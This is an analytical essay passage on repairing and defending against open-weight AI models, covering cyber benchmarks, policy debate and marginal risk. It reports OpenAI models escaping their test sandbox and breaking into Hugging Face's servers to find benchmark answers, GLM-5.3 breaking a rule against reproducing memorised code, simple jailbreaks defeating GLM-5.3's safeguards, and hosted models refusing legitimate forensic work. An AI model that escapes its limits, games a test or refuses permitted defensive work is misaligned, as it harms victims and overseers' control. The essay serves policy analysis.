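A deployer's repair protects its copy from outsiders and from its own employees. The clinic that trained its model to ignore hidden instructions in email is invented, but companies do retrain open models to correct behavior they object to. DeepSeek-R1 avoided subjects that the Chinese government censors, or repeated the government's position on them. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity collected questions on about 300 of those subjects, fine-tuned the model to answer them, and published the result as R1 1776, without needing DeepSeek's help or permission.

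Perplexity was making a model refuse less, which is easier than making it refuse more. Public examples of a deployer closing a security hole in its model are harder to find, perhaps because a company gains little by announcing that someone exploited its model.

A deployer can also switch to a model that better resists agent hijacking, the kind of attack the clinic faced. CAISI (2026), the US government's center for testing AI models, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 may resist hijacking better than other Chinese open-weight models the center had evaluated.

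Hosts can stop some hostile users as well as outsiders, because customers don't control the copy of the model they use. When Microsoft began hosting DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, it applied its own content filter to the model by default. But Microsoft let customers opt out, and anyone it turned away could run the same weights elsewhere, as with Amazon's hosting of gpt-oss-120b.

### Flaws that researchers publish

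The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). The model refused none of them and completed three, the strongest result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

Irregular also found a flaw that matters to honest deployers. In a separate test that involved no attack, it told the model to look for vulnerabilities without reproducing code from memory. The model repeatedly reproduced code anyway and used it to reach correct answers. It found a shortcut around a rule, much as the purchasing agent in an earlier example found a phrase that produced discounts. Irregular advised companies to monitor the model's reasoning as well as its answers, and to test how reliably it obeys restrictions before giving it more access.

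A cautious company can act on this advice the same day, without waiting for Z.ai. But Irregular described the problem without publishing a corrected model, so each deployer has to build its own protection. Criminals can also use the findings to choose which open model to download.

### How Hugging Face investigated a break-in

The best-documented case of an open model helping with a repair began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing several of its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. The models escaped their restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers to look for the benchmark's answers. Investigators later recovered about 17,600 actions the models took between July 9 and July 13, or nearly three a minute, according to the technical timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

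Most of these actions led nowhere, but the investigators had to work out which ones had done damage. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company first gave the logs to leading hosted models. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) reports that the models, Anthropic's Opus and Fable, refused a large part of the work.

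Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The model helped the team reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. It also deciphered most of the attacker's encrypted code. The company says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and that none of the stolen credentials in the logs left its systems.

Hugging Face distributes open models, so it has a commercial interest in this account, but OpenAI confirms that the investigation with open models was already under way when OpenAI's staff got in touch. Hugging Face says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It recommends that defenders have a capable model vetted and ready to run on their own machines before they need it.

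The developer of a hosted model could reduce the problem by giving vetted investigators fewer restrictions. But it would have to set this up before the break-in, and the victim would still have to send its secrets to another company. Keeping an open model ready therefore seems sensible even if hosted filters improve.

The case is weaker support for the claim that others can repair open models. GLM-5.2 helped repair the system under attack, not an AI model. OpenAI still controlled the attacking models, and it deactivated and encrypted the most capable one, an internal prototype. Nobody could have done that to every copy of an open-weight model.

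### Strengthening the systems that attackers target

After the break-in, Hugging Face closed the two paths through which a malicious dataset had run code on its servers, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. The software company JFrog fixed a previously unknown flaw that OpenAI's models had used to reach the internet. Repairs like these work against any attacker who relies on the same weakness, and they are the only repairs that can stop one who has a private copy of an altered model.

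Defenders can also use AI to look for weaknesses in advance. In April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic study by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), reports that these organizations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

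The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has described what happens to organizations that have not done this work. On November 24, 2026, it reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers use software, originally written for security testing, that directs an AI model through the steps of an attack. They pair it with cheap open models or illegally resold access to hosted ones.

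The NCSC found that the tools exploit no new kinds of weakness. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that they can do nothing a typical attacker couldn't, but they work faster, search more thoroughly and cost little. The usual ways in are default or leaked passwords, badly configured systems and poorly protected connections between programs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*.

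A case from the security company CrowdStrike shows how little the attacker has to know. Someone asked a model to find a way into a healthcare organization in Argentina, without telling it how. Within 90 minutes the model had found and exploited an SQL injection flaw. Such flaws, which programmers have known how to prevent for decades, let an attacker pass commands to a database through an ordinary input such as a search box.

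The NCSC says good security practice can prevent "nearly everything" it has seen, but it gives no count from which to calculate a percentage. Its annual review is consistent with this. According to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, 88% of incidents among large organizations began through one of four familiar routes, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts.

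This is good evidence that defenders could stop most of these attacks without any change to the models, and evidence that many organizations have failed to make simple repairs for years. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, he explains that defenders can't use AI as freely because they risk breaking the systems they are protecting. An attacker whose tool crashes a hospital's server loses very little. Hurried repairs carry a similar risk, and CyberScoop mentions recent outages that seem to have been caused partly by widespread patching of flaws found by AI.

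Some victims have no system to strengthen. A hospital can replace a default password, but a person whose face appears in a fake sexual image has nothing comparable to fix.

### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's answer

The refusals during the Hugging Face investigation soon became part of a political dispute over whether the US government should restrict open models, especially Chinese ones. On July 19, White House adviser David Sacks accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. He also said that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had fixed 15 critical security bugs after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to.

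Five days later, a group of companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which NVIDIA posted. The signatories concede the main point against them. They write that weights are beyond the developer's control after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they oppose a ban, and they give these reasons:

- Attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and respond to attacks.
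- Open models let many independent teams find vulnerabilities and fix them, as open-source software does.
- Closed models can also suffer breaches or fail in ways that outsiders can't detect.
- If a few closed models dominate, each becomes a single point of failure for everyone who depends on it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a company statement on July 27 that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open-weight models, and he described those without dangerous abilities as a public good. He argued that forbidding US businesses to use Chinese models would not stop misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. He instead supports limits on chip exports to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

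Amodei doubts the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access to powerful models necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely and wants tests before release to settle the matter. He also acknowledges that open models may become safer, and cites research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training models in separable parts.

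Both sides have money at stake. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that Microsoft coordinated the letter and that 235 companies had signed it by early August. NVIDIA sells the chips people need to run their own models. Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers and host other companies' models, Meta and Mistral publish weights, and Hugging Face distributes them. OpenAI, which sells hosted models but has also published gpt-oss, signed later.

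Anthropic did not sign. It earns money from hosted models, and capable free models put pressure on its prices. Amodei acknowledges that a ban would protect US companies from competition and says this has never been his goal. His other proposals could still help Anthropic, since action against distillation would make it harder for rivals to train on Claude's answers.

These interests are a reason to check each side's claims against evidence from elsewhere. The Hugging Face case supports the signatories' claim that defenders need capable models they can run themselves, and Irregular's tests support their claim that outsiders find flaws. The comparison with open-source software is weaker for fixing flaws, because programmers can read a faulty line of code and correct it, but nobody can fix a model by reading its billions of weights.

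### How far open models trail closed ones

Much of the disagreement over attackers and defenders is about timing, and therefore about how much warning the lag between closed and open models gives defenders.

The estimate of four to seven months mentioned earlier comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. The institute tested models on 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that require ten years of experience. It also tested them in simulated company networks, one of which requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

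AISI compared each open model with the closed models that had reached the same level earlier. The lag had shrunk from a range of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI is more confident in the lower figure, which came from the short tasks, because it had fewer simulated networks. Those networks also had no defenders trying to stop the attack.

CAISI's separate assessment of GLM-5.2, completed on July 8, produced fairly similar results. CAISI rated the model's hacking skills as similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier, and its overall ability as equal to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was about six months older.

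Both assessments predate GLM-5.3, and the newer results vary with the test:

- On an index that combines hacking tests, GLM-5.3 stands where the best closed models stood six to seven months earlier, according to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI.
- On a test of attacks on Chrome, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, as Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports. Z.ai published the weights less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.
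- In simulated company networks built by the testing firm Vals, a DeepSeek model completed 73% of tasks on average and OpenAI's restricted hacking model, Daybreak, completed 81%, according to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*.
- In a November test by the security company A Security, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws planted in web applications and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash found 86%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*.

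In the last result, the open model's lead amounts to only about one flaw per run, since each application had just 14 planted flaws. The comparison also left out Anthropic's models. A new open model doesn't always close the gap. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) rated Kimi K3 significantly below the newest closed models. Together, the results suggest that roughly four to seven months is still a fair estimate of how far open models lag in hacking, though they are closer on some individual skills.

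Measuring the lag in ability also leaves out differences in price. AISI calculated that one long run in a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far in the main network, but an attacker could buy about 71 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

### Whether a few months are enough

Suppose defenders get a powerful closed model *L* days before an open model matches it. They take *D* days to find a flaw and write a repair, after which half of the remaining machines install the repair every *H* days. If *L* is greater than *D*, the share of machines still vulnerable when the open model arrives is

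2^(−(*L* − *D*)/*H*).

The table assumes that *D* is 30 days and counts a month as 30 days.

| Lag | Half install every 14 days | Half install every 60 days | Half install every 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1% | 35% | 71% |
| 7 months | Under 0.1% | 13% | 50% |
| 10 months | Under 0.1% | 4% | 35% |

A web browser that updates itself might belong in the first column, and old equipment in a power station in the last, or beyond it if nobody can update the equipment at all. Four months may be enough for well-maintained software, but for neglected systems, whether anyone ever installs the repair matters more than the difference between four months and ten. The weaknesses in the NCSC's report fall under neglected systems, since the remedies existed long before the models did.

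Attackers can also work backward from published repairs, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox, and the cost can be low. Given public information about a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and another known flaw, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined them into a working attack. Kumari reports that this took 20 minutes of human attention, eight hours of model running time and $20.40.

The argument also assumes that defenders get the stronger model first. The members of Project Glasswing did. Hugging Face had access to Opus and Fable when it needed them, but the models' safeguards blocked much of the work. A closed model gives no head start to a defender who can't use it for defense, so programs for trusted users matter as much as the length of the lag.

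Biology is a much harder test. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while defense would take years even in the best case. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the US program to speed up COVID-19 vaccines. The US authorized its first vaccine in December 2020, about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, and vaccinating most of the world took far longer. An 11-month wait would make *D* greater than *L* in the formula, so nobody would be protected when the open model arrived.

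Defenders could prepare without knowing which virus to expect, by screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling masks and improving ventilation. But these are projects for governments and take years, much longer than the few months between model releases. Even with a head start, defenders also can't update everyone's immune system automatically, as they can with software.

The lag in biology is also not well measured. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking results. Open models could be further behind in biology if their developers filtered the training data thoroughly, which would give defenders more time. But CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused fewer sensitive biology questions than the US models in its comparison.

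### Marginal risk

Supporters of open release often argue that a new model should count as dangerous only to the extent that it adds to the harm people can already cause. This added harm is the model's marginal risk. Suppose attackers would cause 100 serious incidents next year with existing tools, and 104 if they also had a new open model. The marginal risk is four incidents, even if attackers use the new model in 60 of the 104, because they would have caused 56 of those anyway.

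This is a sensible way to judge a single release. It avoids blaming developers for harm they could not have prevented, and it can also account for benefits. If defenders used the same model to prevent ten incidents, the release would have reduced the total.

The answer depends heavily on which tools count as already available. Claude Mythos Preview existed before GLM-5.3 and did slightly better on the Chrome test, but Anthropic had restricted it to selected defenders, so the scores alone don't show that GLM-5.3 added nothing. Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests and never worked against Claude models with their safeguards in place. These researchers work for a competitor of Z.ai, though Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 refused none of the attack tasks it was given. It is fairer to compare GLM-5.3 with what attackers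 could already use, which includes GLM-5.2 and whatever hosted access resellers provide illegally.

The same reasoning can weaken the case for restricting closed models. Lawfare describes freely available models as extremely useful for many hacking tasks and says that "the genie is out of the bottle". If so, a company that withholds a closed model of similar ability prevents less harm than it once would have. It still prevents some harm if its model is better at the hardest steps.

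The main objection to marginal risk is that small increases accumulate, as in the earlier example of five companies that each raise a dangerous score by three points. The increases can also compound. If each new open model raises the number of incidents by 4%, ten releases raise it from 100 to about 148, even though each developer can truthfully say that its own model added only 4%.

A small change in a test score can also mean a larger change in risk. Kumari reports that on one of Anthropic's tests of attacks on compiled programs, GLM-5.2 took full control in none of the selected tasks and GLM-5.3 did so in 4%. An attacker who can easily retry may care more that success has become possible than that the gain was only four points.

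The comparison can also fail when several developers release similar models at about the same time. Suppose two companies each plan to publish a model that would enable the same 40 extra incidents. Each can say that its release adds nothing, because the other model would be available anyway. If both follow that reasoning, the 40 incidents happen and neither company counts them in its assessment.

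A regulator could avoid both problems by also comparing every release with a fixed baseline, such as what attackers could do at the start of 2026. The tenth developer in the earlier example would then have to report the total increase of 48% as well as its own 4%. It would have to explain why adding to that total was acceptable, though it would not be to blame for all of it.
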